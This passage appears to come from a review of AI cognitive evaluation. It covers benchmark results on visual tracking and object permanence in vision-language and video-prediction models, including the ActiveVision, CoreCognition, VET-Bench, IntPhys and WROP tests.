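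To measure a whole profile, researchers need a list of abilities and human scores for each. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Under the proposal, researchers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms at each ability. According to the paper, a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do.

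Their profiles are hypothetical because they think existing benchmarks cover attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition too poorly. They also say that earlier proposals, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, leave out parts of human thought and lack robust comparisons with people.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that the gaps come from missing training data. Models learn largely from what people write, which records the results of thinking more often than the thinking itself. The paper therefore predicts that models will be weak at skills such as noticing that a plan isn't working. Mineault and colleagues asked leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write a web application with three chess puzzles in which White can checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board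 with movable pieces, but the puzzles often started from impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would have checked the puzzles. Mineault and colleagues expect developers to fix this particular failure. Their general explanation is harder to test, because almost any weakness could be blamed on something missing from the training data.

Mineault and colleagues also compare how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a system were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completed half the time. For leading models since GPT-4, they are about a fifth as long, and for people about a twenty-fifth. So the risk of failure drops as work continues, and it drops more for people than for models. The researchers attribute this difference to people's ability to recover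 from mistakes. The models' ratio has barely changed while the length of task they complete half the time has grown 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, so they may still be weak at recovering from mistakes despite improving overall. But a group of workers with unequal skills would show the same pattern as people do here even if nobody corrected a mistake, because the weaker workers would fail early and leave only the stronger ones.

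### The ActiveVision exam

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) found a much clearer gap. The exam, ActiveVision, has 85 questions of 17 kinds that people can't answer at a glance, such as following one rope through a tangle or counting the shapes that appear only once. A program draws each puzzle, so the researchers know the answer, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph. Three of the models also took the exam as agents that could write and run their own image-processing code.

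| Test-taker | Correct without tools | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |
| Three people (average) | 96.1% | – |

GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of question. The models missed a larger share of items when there were more to count. Marking was strict, so a model that counted nine loops out of ten got no credit. But strict marking doesn't explain all the failures. When the models had to list the points or regions along a line, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and they never completed a list correctly.

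Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Switching to a different method, writing code, helped far more, so this resembles a qualitative barrier. The code worked best for comparing shapes. All three agents that wrote code still scored zero at counting tangled loops, and they often failed to notice that their code had misread the picture. They took 12 to 15 minutes per question, compared with about half a minute for people.

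Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its tools. Tested that way, Fable 5 scored 50.6%, which left a much smaller but still large gap. The exam is also small, its pictures are artificial, and only three people took it. Mineault and colleagues observe that recent benchmarks for language and advanced reasoning have become too easy for models within about two years, so newer models may soon do better on this one too.

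The result also shows that AI can be weak at one part of an ability it is rated strong at overall. These models could not reliably follow a line across a picture, yet Mineault and colleagues reproduce a classification that puts visual perception among the abilities at which AI is already strong, and sometimes superhuman. That rating may be accurate for recognising what is in a picture.

### An experiment with two known layers

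Finding out why a large model fails is hard because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps it needs or uses. Tsiokos avoided this problem by inventing a task with two known layers and training very small networks on it.

In each round, the network reads four records, each of which puts a weight in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low if it is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next round:

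| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network has to predict these odds. After a neutral round, the current totals aren't enough, because the odds depend on whether the last non-neutral total was high or low.

Tsiokos trained three networks on the predictions alone. The networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the 0.0135 bits of a predictor that had perfect information about the current round but used none from earlier ones. Tsiokos then tested the networks on sequences in which up to eight neutral rounds followed a high or low one. The worst predictions were wrong by about 0.25, the whole difference between the two rows of the table and the error a network would make if it had the switch in the wrong position. Such failures barely affect the average because long neutral runs are rare. The chance of eight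 neutral rounds in a row is 1 in 65,536.

In a later version of the experiment, Tsiokos tested the three networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. They got 58, 328 and 87 of them wrong, nearly always when the slot 1 total was next to a cutoff.

To see how much of the addition the first networks had learned, Tsiokos trained a simple program to read the totals from their internal states. It recovered the slot 1 total 97–98% of the time. For the other four slots, which the predictions never use, its accuracy fell from 24–37% to 5–10% during training. When Tsiokos changed the task so that all five totals mattered, the program recovered each of them about 90% of the time. A child who can do algebra can usually add, but these networks did well at the upper task with only the part of the lower one that it required.

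Learning the totals did not ensure that a network used them. Networks that Tsiokos also trained to output the totals still misread between 331 and 725 sets. When Tsiokos fed those outputs into the prediction, the number of misread sets dropped to between 39 and 117. Further training could also destroy what a network had learned. When Tsiokos trained networks that added perfectly on prediction alone, they were right in only 5 to 518 of 1,555 test cases after a single update.

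The experiment used one artificial task and only three networks in each condition, each with about 40,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Some failures remained even when Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, and he could not explain all of them. Much larger models may learn differently. Still, the experiment shows that a network can have a very low average error without fully learning a simpler underlying skill.

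### Why a common factor can't rule out a gap

AI models can show a strong common factor and still be far worse than people at some tasks, because the factor only describes how models differ from one another. Before looking for factors, Zhu rescaled every benchmark so that the average model scored zero. If we did this to the ActiveVision results without tools, the models' average of 5 correct answers out of 85 would become zero. GPT-5.5, with 9, would be about one and a half standard deviations above average, and we couldn't tell from the rescaled scores that people get about 82. If every model had scored zero on the exam, it could not have contributed to a common factor, just as a capacity that every adult has can't contribute to human *g*.

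The factor studies do support a more limited prediction, that a model that beats its predecessors on most benchmarks will probably beat them on another of the same kind. This may not hold for an unusual test. Claude Fable 5 led most reasoning and coding leaderboards, but four of the other five models did better on ActiveVision without tools. The models gave so few correct answers that this order could easily be due to chance.

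In the earlier example, a machine that had to beat people at 50 abilities was far more likely to succeed if those abilities rose and fell together. On the evidence so far, today's models are closer to that case than to one where abilities vary independently. But the example assumed a 90% chance of beating people at each ability. If the machine had only a 10% chance at one of them, its chance of beating people at all 50 could not exceed 10%, however closely the abilities were linked.

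## Object permanence tests on models that answer questions

Object permanence is a good test for such a gap because people acquire it so early. A vision-language model takes pictures or video along with text and replies in text, so researchers can test it much as they would a child old enough to talk, by hiding an object and asking where it is. The replies are easy to score but hard to interpret, since a model can get the location of a hidden ball wrong for several reasons.

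### CoreCognition

Li and colleagues drew on developmental psychology to build CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions that test 12 abilities. They sorted the abilities by Piaget's stages. The earliest stage includes object permanence and seeing where one object ends and the next begins. Taking another person's viewpoint comes later, and understanding intentions, machines and tools comes last.

The object permanence questions draw on classic experiments with infants. In a typical video, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. The model then has to say where the ball is.

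Li and colleagues tested 230 models with 11 prompts each. They asked every question several times with the options in a different order, so that a model couldn't gain by favouring the first option. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| | Permanence | Another's viewpoint | Tool use | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 91.6 | 67.9 |
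| OpenAI o1 | 57.0 | 55.2 | 98.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 43.1 | 96.9 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.2 | 34.8 | 95.5 | 61.4 |

InternVL3-78B had the best object permanence score of the 30 models in the published comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as random guessing among three cups. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe current systems.

The models generally did better on abilities that children acquire late than on those they acquire early, and sometimes did better than people on the late ones. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy against model size for each ability. Accuracy rose significantly less steeply with size for seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages, including object permanence, than for the abilities from the last stage. For taking another's viewpoint, accuracy fell as size increased. On ten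 of the 12 abilities, models that reasoned before answering did no better than similar models that didn't, and on taking another's viewpoint they did worse.

They conclude that scaling alone will not give models these abilities. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a slow rise in scores with size across existing models does not show a barrier, and models of different sizes also differ in their training. The format of the questions also differs between stages. Tool-use questions need only still images, whereas the cup games need video, which only 41 of the models accepted. Many of the others could take several still images, but these may not have shown every movement of the cups.

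One prompt that described the concept behind the question raised average accuracy by over 6%. So some wrong answers came from models that had relevant knowledge but didn't apply it.

Across models, permanence scores correlated only weakly with most of the abilities from the last stage. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' advanced abilities lack a proper foundation. It could also mean that those abilities don't need the same foundation in a machine. Similarly, Tsiokos's small networks learned only the part of the addition that they needed, and still predicted well.

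### Concept hacking

A model can also answer correctly without tracking the ball. If the ball usually ends up under the cup where it started, the model can score well by naming that cup. Li and colleagues checked for such shortcuts with a control they call concept hacking. They altered the pictures in 45 questions to reverse the correct answer, but kept the wording and irrelevant details the same.

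One of the original pictures shows a bridge of constant width that seems to narrow with distance. To reverse the answer, the altered picture must show a bridge that really narrows. A model that has merely learned that bridges in photographs keep their width will answer incorrectly.

Li and colleagues credit a model with the concept only if it gets both versions right. If it gets only the original right, they infer that it used a shortcut. If it gets the original wrong, they infer that it lacks the concept, even if it gets the altered version right, because faulty reasoning can lead to the right answer when the alteration reverses which answer is correct.

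Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. People did equally well on both, but almost no model did. GPT-4o did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Larger models were not consistently closer to the human pattern. These results are good evidence that ordinary scores overstate what these models understood, but 45 pairs for 12 abilities are too few to show much about object permanence in particular.

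### The shell game in March 2026

Models can sometimes find the ball in a video of a cup game without tracking it. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) examined the real cup games in the Perception Test, an established collection of videos for testing models. In many of them, the cups were transparent or looked different from each other, so a model could find the ball from a single frame. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 80% of the full set correctly. On the 65 videos with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it got 31%, which is no better than guessing.

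Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, which removes these clues. It has 50 computer-generated videos of cup games and 50 of card games, in which the viewer has to follow a queen after it turns face down. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and shows five swaps among three identical objects. Once the target is out of sight, no single frame shows where it is or which objects are changing places. In March 2026, every existing model they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

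The models failed in three ways:

- Some gave a bare answer that appeared to be a guess.
- Some saw where the ball started but described the shuffle too vaguely to follow it. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote that the cups moved around and then returned to their original positions.
- Models with stronger reasoning, such as Gemini 3 Pro, listed a series of swaps and correctly worked out where those swaps would leave the ball. But the swaps they listed were not the ones in the video.

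Changing the number of swaps helped locate the problem. With no swaps, most models were almost always right, but Google's Gemini 3 models often reported swaps that hadn't happened. Even they were nearly always right when asked where the ball was at the *start*. A single swap caused a sharp drop in accuracy, and a few more reduced it to chance. Using only two cups didn't help, even though a viewer then needs to know only whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

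Liu and Lee connect these failures to the proof that a one-pass transformer can't follow arbitrarily long lists of swaps. But that proof applies only to five or more objects, so it can't explain why a model loses one of three cups after a single swap.

Training is a better explanation. Molmo2, an open model, had learned to trace objects through videos, but it guessed when asked directly where the queen ended up. Liu and Lee trained it for three minutes on 300 text examples that listed the object's coordinates at half-second intervals before giving the answer. Its accuracy on VET-Bench rose from near chance to 91%. The examples contained no video, so Molmo2 must already have been able to follow the objects but hadn't used that ability to answer the question.

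### Models that reason before answering

By the autumn, some models could solve VET-Bench without special training. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94% of the cup games and 96% of the card games, and that GPT-6.1 Sol solved all of them. On 107 real cup games from the Perception Test that Liu and Lee had filtered to remove shortcuts, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.5%. Both models reasoned before answering, but on the real games GPT-6.1 Sol used an average of 125 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5.

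The test videos were public before GPT-6.1 Sol's training, so the model might have memorised the answers. Yang and colleagues therefore generated 56 new card games, and the model got all of them right. They also mirrored 103 of the real videos, which swaps left and right, and its accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 91.3%. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain these results.

Open models, which anyone can download, were still near chance in October. Models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reasoned before answering did no better than the others, since reasoning helps little when a model misreads the swaps.

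*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) gives the clearest evidence of what reasoning adds. Both open and closed models still guessed when they had to answer directly. GPT-6 Sol got 30% of the VET-Bench cup games right when it answered directly and 84% when it could reason first. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 got 96% of the cup games right, and the two models scored between 84% and 100% across the cup and card games.

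Ye and colleagues then generated cup videos with 16 swaps instead of five. They also lengthened the games in a separate benchmark, MET-Bench, which shows each swap as a still image, from ten swaps to 50. Claude Opus 5.5 fell to 34% on the longer cup videos and 40% on the longer MET-Bench games, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78% and 97%.

Longer games give a model more chances to slip, and a simple calculation shows how much of the fall this explains. Suppose a model has the same chance *e* of losing the ball at every swap, and guesses among the three cups once it has lost it. Its accuracy after *n* swaps is then

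$$A_n = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}(1-e)^n$$

We can estimate *e* from the short games and use it to predict the scores on the longer ones:

| Model and game | Short game | Long game, predicted | Long game, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, videos (5 and 16 swaps) | 84% | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Sol, still images (10 and 50 swaps) | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, videos (5 and 16 swaps) | 96% | 88% | 34% |
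| Claude Opus 5.5, still images (10 and 50 swaps) | 97.6% | 89% | 40% |

GPT-6 Sol did at least as well as this predicts. The gap on the 16-swap videos could be chance, because its short-game score comes from only 50 videos. Claude Opus 5.5 did far worse than predicted on both kinds of game, so rare, independent slips adding up can't explain its results. Perhaps it doesn't examine every frame of a long game, or merges several swaps in its reasoning, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

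### A model that tracks the ball without writing

Ye and colleagues also built a model that tracks the ball internally and answers with a single token. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model in which eight of the layers use attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use information from earlier parts of its input. An attention layer normally stores a record of each frame as it was when it entered that layer. If the layer computes the ball's position after one swap, it can't use that result to process the next swap. Only a later layer can, and the model eventually runs out of layers.

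In the new model, RecurrentVLM, each attention layer instead records its own output after every two frames (a quarter of a second of video). It can then combine that output with the next movement, so a longer video gets more updates without needing more layers.

They trained RecurrentVLM on cup and card videos with up to eight swaps and on still-image games with up to 30. During training, it had to give the ball's position after every pair of video frames or every still image, and again at the end. For comparison, they trained the original Qwen model on the same data in the same way, but for twice as many steps.

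| Test | Swaps | Most swaps in training | RecurrentVLM | Without recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VET-Bench | 5 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| MET-Bench | 10 | 30 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| Longer cup videos | 16 | 8 | 91% | 37% |
| Longer still-image games | 50 | 30 | 99% | 38% |

RecurrentVLM still scored 84% on games with 100 swaps, more than three times as many as in training. It needed both changes to succeed. When Ye and colleagues removed the position questions from its training, it stayed at chance even on short games.

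They also trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from the models' internal states. In the model without recurrence, the position first appeared about one attention layer deeper for every two additional swaps, and the model ran out of layers after about ten swaps. Combining the swaps in pairs, as described earlier, would have required far fewer layers, but the model didn't learn that method. In RecurrentVLM, the classifier could usually read the position after the fourth attention layer, however many swaps there were.

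To check that RecurrentVLM used this memory, the researchers copied it from one game into another halfway through. In 98% of cases, the model's later answers matched the game the memory came from. This is much better evidence of an internal representation of a hidden object than a high score alone.

Long games were a qualitative barrier for the standard design, since more training on the same data didn't get past it and a different method did. But when Ye and colleagues trained both versions on general questions about videos, RecurrentVLM, which uses the new method, did 1.8 percentage points worse overall. It was better at questions about the result of an action but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events.

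### What a wrong answer shows

A person who loses track of the ball in a fast shell game still knows that it is under one of the cups. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong answer may lack object permanence, but it may also be unable to see the movements properly, or see them but be unable to keep track of so many. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one part of the game at a time.

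Researchers can test perception by marking the swaps clearly. VideoReasonBench adds arrows that show which objects are changing places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% on it but near chance on VET-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that perception is the problem. GPT-6 Sol's remaining trouble also seems to be with seeing the swaps rather than remembering their results, since it followed 50 swaps almost perfectly in still images but made more mistakes with 16, and even with five, in moving video.

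A tracking failure shows up when the number of swaps increases but each one stays equally clear. Claude Opus 5.5's fall from 97.6% to 40% on the still-image games is a tracking failure, unless the extra images made each image harder for it to see.

Yang and colleagues came closer to isolating the problem by having another program number the cups and track them through the video. They asked a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which numbered cup the ball was under just after it disappeared. They then told the model in words where that cup had ended up and asked the original question. The model's accuracy on the VET-Bench cup games rose from 28% to 100%.

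So the model could identify which cup held a ball it could no longer see, but it had no way to follow that cup among identical ones. When they showed it the numbered cups but asked where the ball was at the *end*, it scored 28% again. Its accuracy also fell to 38% when they gave it the correct facts and the video together, apparently because it relied on its own reading of the video over those facts. On the real cup games, the method raised accuracy only from 34% to 51%, mostly because the model chose the wrong cup at the start or the program lost track of one of the cups.

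These results don't prove that the models have object permanence. Yang and colleagues supplied text that gave the ball's location, so the model didn't have to infer that a ball moves with its cup. In the games without swaps, a model can answer correctly by reporting where it last saw the ball. Because every answer in a standard shell game names a cup, a model could pass without representing the ball as something that still exists.

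A better test would include "nowhere" among the answers. In half of the videos, the experimenter could visibly take the ball out of the cup and carry it away before the shuffle. A model with object permanence should answer "nowhere" for those videos and name a cup for the rest. This would apply concept hacking directly to object permanence.

CoreCognition's permanence score is ambiguous in the same way as the shell game, because its videos also show cups being shuffled. GPT-4o could have scored 53% by handling permanence well but tracking the cups poorly, so the score does not establish that GPT-4o treated hidden objects as if they had ceased to exist.

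### Whether written reasoning counts

GPT-6 Sol can find the ball if it is allowed to write down its reasoning first, and guesses otherwise. Whether it has object permanence depends partly on whether we count the written reasoning as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its tools, and this would presumably cover written reasoning too. A note that the ball is now under the middle cup also represents a hidden object as being somewhere, as the definition of object permanence requires. People may rely on something similar, since Liu and Lee suggest that our eye movements update the ball's position step by step, as written reasoning does for a model.

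We can't rely for every use on a capacity that disappears when a model has to answer immediately. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 984 tokens for each 12-second VET-Bench video. Writing that much is fine for answering questions about a recording, but it might be too slow for a robot that has to reach for a moving cup.

A model with stable object permanence should also keep it when the game changes. Claude Opus 5.5 fails when the game gets longer. The version of Molmo2 that writes coordinates also falls short. It scored 92% and 90% on the two VET-Bench games in Yang and colleagues' comparison but only 33% on the real cup games. RecurrentVLM handles longer games without needing to write anything, but Ye and colleagues trained it on these particular games, so we don't know whether it would keep track of a ball that rolled behind a sofa.

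GPT-6.1 Sol shows the strongest evidence of object permanence, since it succeeded on real, mirrored and newly generated videos with little reasoning. Yang and colleagues did not test it without reasoning or on games of 50 swaps, so it might still fail under those conditions.

All of these models also had help that Baillargeon's infants did not, because the question told them which object to look for.

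## Object permanence tests on models that predict or generate video

Researchers can test a model that predicts video by hiding an object and examining what the model predicts for the place where the object should be. This is closer to what Baillargeon measured in infants than asking the model questions would be. Many AI researchers want to use such predictors as world models, which forecast how a scene will develop so that a robot, for example, can plan its movements. Plans based on these forecasts will be bad if objects disappear from the forecasts whenever something covers them.

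### Surprise at impossible videos

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives two examples of systems that represent hidden objects because they were designed to. ADEPT (2019) keeps a running estimate of each object's state, even while the object is out of sight. PLATO (2022) learned to respond differently to possible and impossible events, but from input already divided into objects. These systems show that a machine can have something like object permanence, but not whether a general-purpose network would acquire it from ordinary video.

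IntPhys, a test by Ronan Riochet and colleagues, adapts the violation-of-expectation method to AI. It consists of pairs of computer-generated videos, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out in only one. A system gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) used IntPhys to test V-JEPA, a network developed at Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns small blocks of video into lists of numbers, called representations. Its predictor uses the representations of visible blocks to estimate those of blocks that the researchers have hidden. Training reduces the difference between these estimates and the encoder's representations of the hidden blocks, so V-JEPA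 never has to predict individual pixels.

After training, the same difference measures the model's "surprise". This surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of the IntPhys pairs, although V-JEPA had not trained on the test. Untrained networks, a network that predicts pixels and two models that answer in text, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all scored close to chance. On every kind of event in a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. A version trained on only 128 hours of video also beat chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects.

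The 98% is a best case, because the researchers chose the amount of preceding video that gave each model its highest score on each kind of event. V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. IntPhys also can't show why the error was higher. A sudden jump or disappearance might raise it because such events are rare in ordinary video, regardless of what the predictor represented while the object was hidden. Xie and Alanwar ran a later version, V-JEPA 2, on films of magic tricks. They could not distinguish its errors from the effect of movement on the screen, and the errors did not identify the moments that viewers had rated as surprising.

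### Two versions of the same scene

Xie and Alanwar therefore devised a more direct test, which they call a belief probe. They drew short videos of a ball rolling in a straight line across a patterned background, with up to four rectangles moving above it. Each video has two versions. In one, the ball keeps rolling, and in the other it vanishes at a certain frame. The two versions are identical up to that frame, and afterwards they differ only in the strip along the ball's path. The test then has four steps:

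1. The researchers remove the strip from the encoder's input, starting at the frame where the versions diverge. The encoder processes everything else.
2. The predictor estimates the representation of the missing strip.
3. The encoder separately processes both complete versions, which gives the correct representation of the strip with the ball and without it.
4. The researchers check which of the two the estimate is closer to.

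V-JEPA 2 was tested without further training on 60 scenes, with balls of four sizes, and a result was recorded for every 0.27 seconds of video. The "belief" that the ball is still there is measured as the percentage of scenes in which the estimate is closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it.

A predictor with no memory would probably fill the strip with background, which counts as "no ball", so 50% is not the right baseline. Xie and Alanwar instead compared each result with a control in which the ball never appears. They also tested a ball that had stopped moving before they hid it. These are some of the results, as percentages of scenes, with the networks in order of size:

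| | Moving, at once | Moving, 0.27 s | Moving, 1.07 s | Still, 0.27 s | Still, 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 12 |
| ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 3 | 83 | 52 |
| ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| ViT-H, ball never shown | 30 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

For a moving ball, ViT-H's score fell from 92% to 0% within 0.27 seconds. The largest network, ViT-g, did almost as badly, so greater size did not help. ViT-H did better with a stationary ball, but still much worse than simply copying the last visible image of the strip, which scored 97–98% on average.

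The drop to zero makes the loss look more complete than it was, because each scene counts as either "ball" or "no ball". To see how much of the ball remained, Xie and Alanwar also placed each estimate on a scale between the two versions:

$$\alpha = \frac{(\hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}}) \cdot (z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}})}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

Here *ẑ* is the predictor's estimate, and the other two terms are the encoder's representations of the strip without and with the ball. The score is 0 if the estimate matches the representation without the ball and 1 if it matches the one with the ball. At 0.27 seconds, when ViT-H counted as having lost the ball in every scene, its average score was 0.48, compared with 0.14 when the ball had never appeared. The average was still 0.33 after almost three seconds. So the estimate retained some information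 about the ball, but too little to change the result of the comparison.

The main test also left nearly everything outside the strip visible, whereas V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of the picture. Xie and Alanwar repeated the test with a mask that covered part of the ball's path throughout the video and hid 90% of the surroundings. ViT-H then kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, before dropping to 27%. The other two networks still lost it within about 0.3 seconds.

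This may be because the predictor fills the gap by extending the surroundings when they are visible, and makes little use of earlier frames. The results of another experiment are consistent with this. When the researchers let the ball reappear at the end of the video, ViT-H's predictions for the hidden period barely changed, except in the step next to the reappearance, where the figure rose from 0 to 15%. A person who saw a ball roll into a tunnel and out again would know it had been inside.

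### Information that the predictor doesn't use

The predictor might lose the ball because the encoder's output lacks the necessary information. To check, Xie and Alanwar drew scenes in which an opaque box closes over the ball and then moves away with it. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the encoder's representation of the closed box whether the ball was inside. The classifier was right 91–100% of the time throughout the 3.5 seconds that followed.

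They then had the box open and examined the predictor's estimate of what was inside. After half a second, the estimate was closer to the version with the ball in only 5% of scenes, and after two seconds in none. They also applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output, and it detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The predictor's estimate left out the ball even though the encoder's output contained that information.

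A new classifier trained on the predictor's output could tell almost perfectly whether a ball had gone into the box earlier. The output thus retained some information about the ball, but did not represent it the way the encoder represents a ball that is present. Anyone using the predictor to plan a robot's next movement would therefore get a forecast of an empty box.

The encoder's success is also less impressive than it sounds, because the encoder processes all the frames of a clip together. Its representation of the closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the ball went in, so it doesn't have to carry the information forward from one clip to the next. When the researchers added a coin to videos of real hands, the encoder's classifier was right only 56–59% of the time once the hand had closed over the coin, barely better than guessing. The clear contrast between encoder and predictor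 therefore holds for rendered boxes but not for real hands, where the encoder loses the object too.

### Training on containers, and the IntPhys score

Xie and Alanwar next trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The belief that the ball was in a moving box rose from at most 5% to 100%, even when the box stayed closed for almost three seconds. It stayed at 0 in controls where the ball never entered. The same program drew the training and test scenes, so a high score is unsurprising, but the score was still 85–97% when they put real video in the background.

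The training also raised ViT-H's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but this gain may not mean that it had learned object permanence. Xie and Alanwar also trained other copies of the predictor on similar scenes without the container lessons. Objects moved normally in one set of scenes and stayed still in another. In a third, every object jumped to a random position in each frame, so nothing in those scenes could teach the network that objects persist.

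| Training | IntPhys score | Moving ball, hidden for 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Containers | 93.3% | – | 100% |
| Objects move, no containers | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

The network trained on moving objects without containers had the highest IntPhys score but still lost track of a ball in a box. The network trained on motionless scenes scored almost as well on IntPhys, though it usually lost track of a moving ball. Even training on randomly jumping objects raised the score by 4.5 points, perhaps because the network adapted to the look of computer-generated scenes.

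Training on real hands had the opposite effect. Xie and Alanwar trained both parts of ViT-H to distinguish a hand that had closed over a coin from a hand that had never held one and a hand whose coin had been removed beforehand. The trained network got all three cases right on a small set of new videos, but its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance. The training may have damaged other abilities, but the score should not have fallen so far if IntPhys measured only object permanence.

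IntPhys can also be scored in several ways. Xie and Alanwar's main version supplied only two frames of context, about a quarter of a second, so the predictor had no information about an object that had disappeared earlier. When they tried to follow Garrido and colleagues' scoring more closely, the untrained ViT-H got 70%, far below the published scores for V-JEPA models. Training still improved scores, but the trained networks ranked in a different order. A high IntPhys score therefore doesn't establish that a network represents an object throughout the time it is hidden, though these results don't show that the original 98% was wrong.

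### Models that generate the missing part of a video

V-JEPA's predictions are lists of numbers, but other models produce video that people can watch and judge. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test for such models called WROP. They wrote 150 small programs, each drawing endless variations of one situation. Ninety concern permanence, such as a ball passing through a tunnel, and 60 concern solidity, such as a ball meeting a barrier. The test uses two videos from each program. A model usually receives the first two and a half seconds and a text prompt, and must generate what happens next.

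Zhang and colleagues compared 14 models. Twenty people watched pairs of generated videos without knowing which models had made them, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Some typical failures were:

- Three balls rolled into a tunnel. In Gemini Omni Flash's video, four came out.
- A ball was under the front cup on a turntable, which then turned halfway round. Seedance 2.5 animated the turn correctly but then revealed the ball under the cup that was now at the front.
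- A ball rolled towards a barrier with a hole half its width. Several of the best-rated models let it pass straight through.
- A cue ball was about to hit six others. Gemini Omni Flash increased the total from seven to at least 12, and then one of the balls vanished.

These examples come from situations that strongly affected the rankings, so we can't use them to estimate how common such mistakes are. The ball on the turntable continued to exist but was under the wrong cup, an error similar to the wrong answers in the shell games. The extra ball in the tunnel is a clearer failure of object permanence.

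Zhang and colleagues also trained a model of their own, PWM-WROP, on 1.5 million videos from the same 150 programs. They turned the viewers' choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, with an average of 1,500:

| Model | How it works | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Remakes the whole scene | 1,724 | 1,629–1,865 |
| MiniMax H3 | Remakes the whole scene | 1,724 | 1,645–1,838 |
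| PWM-WROP | Continues the video | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Remakes the whole scene | 1,650 | 1,554–1,752 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Edits the existing frames | 1,518 | 1,425–1,622 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the video | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues the video | 1,248 | 1,137–1,316 |

PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that continue a video from where it stops. Its lead over Grok Imagine, which came second among the four, implies that viewers would prefer it about 78% of the time. It did better at permanence than at solidity, coming first when a moving screen covered a group of objects but eighth at collisions.

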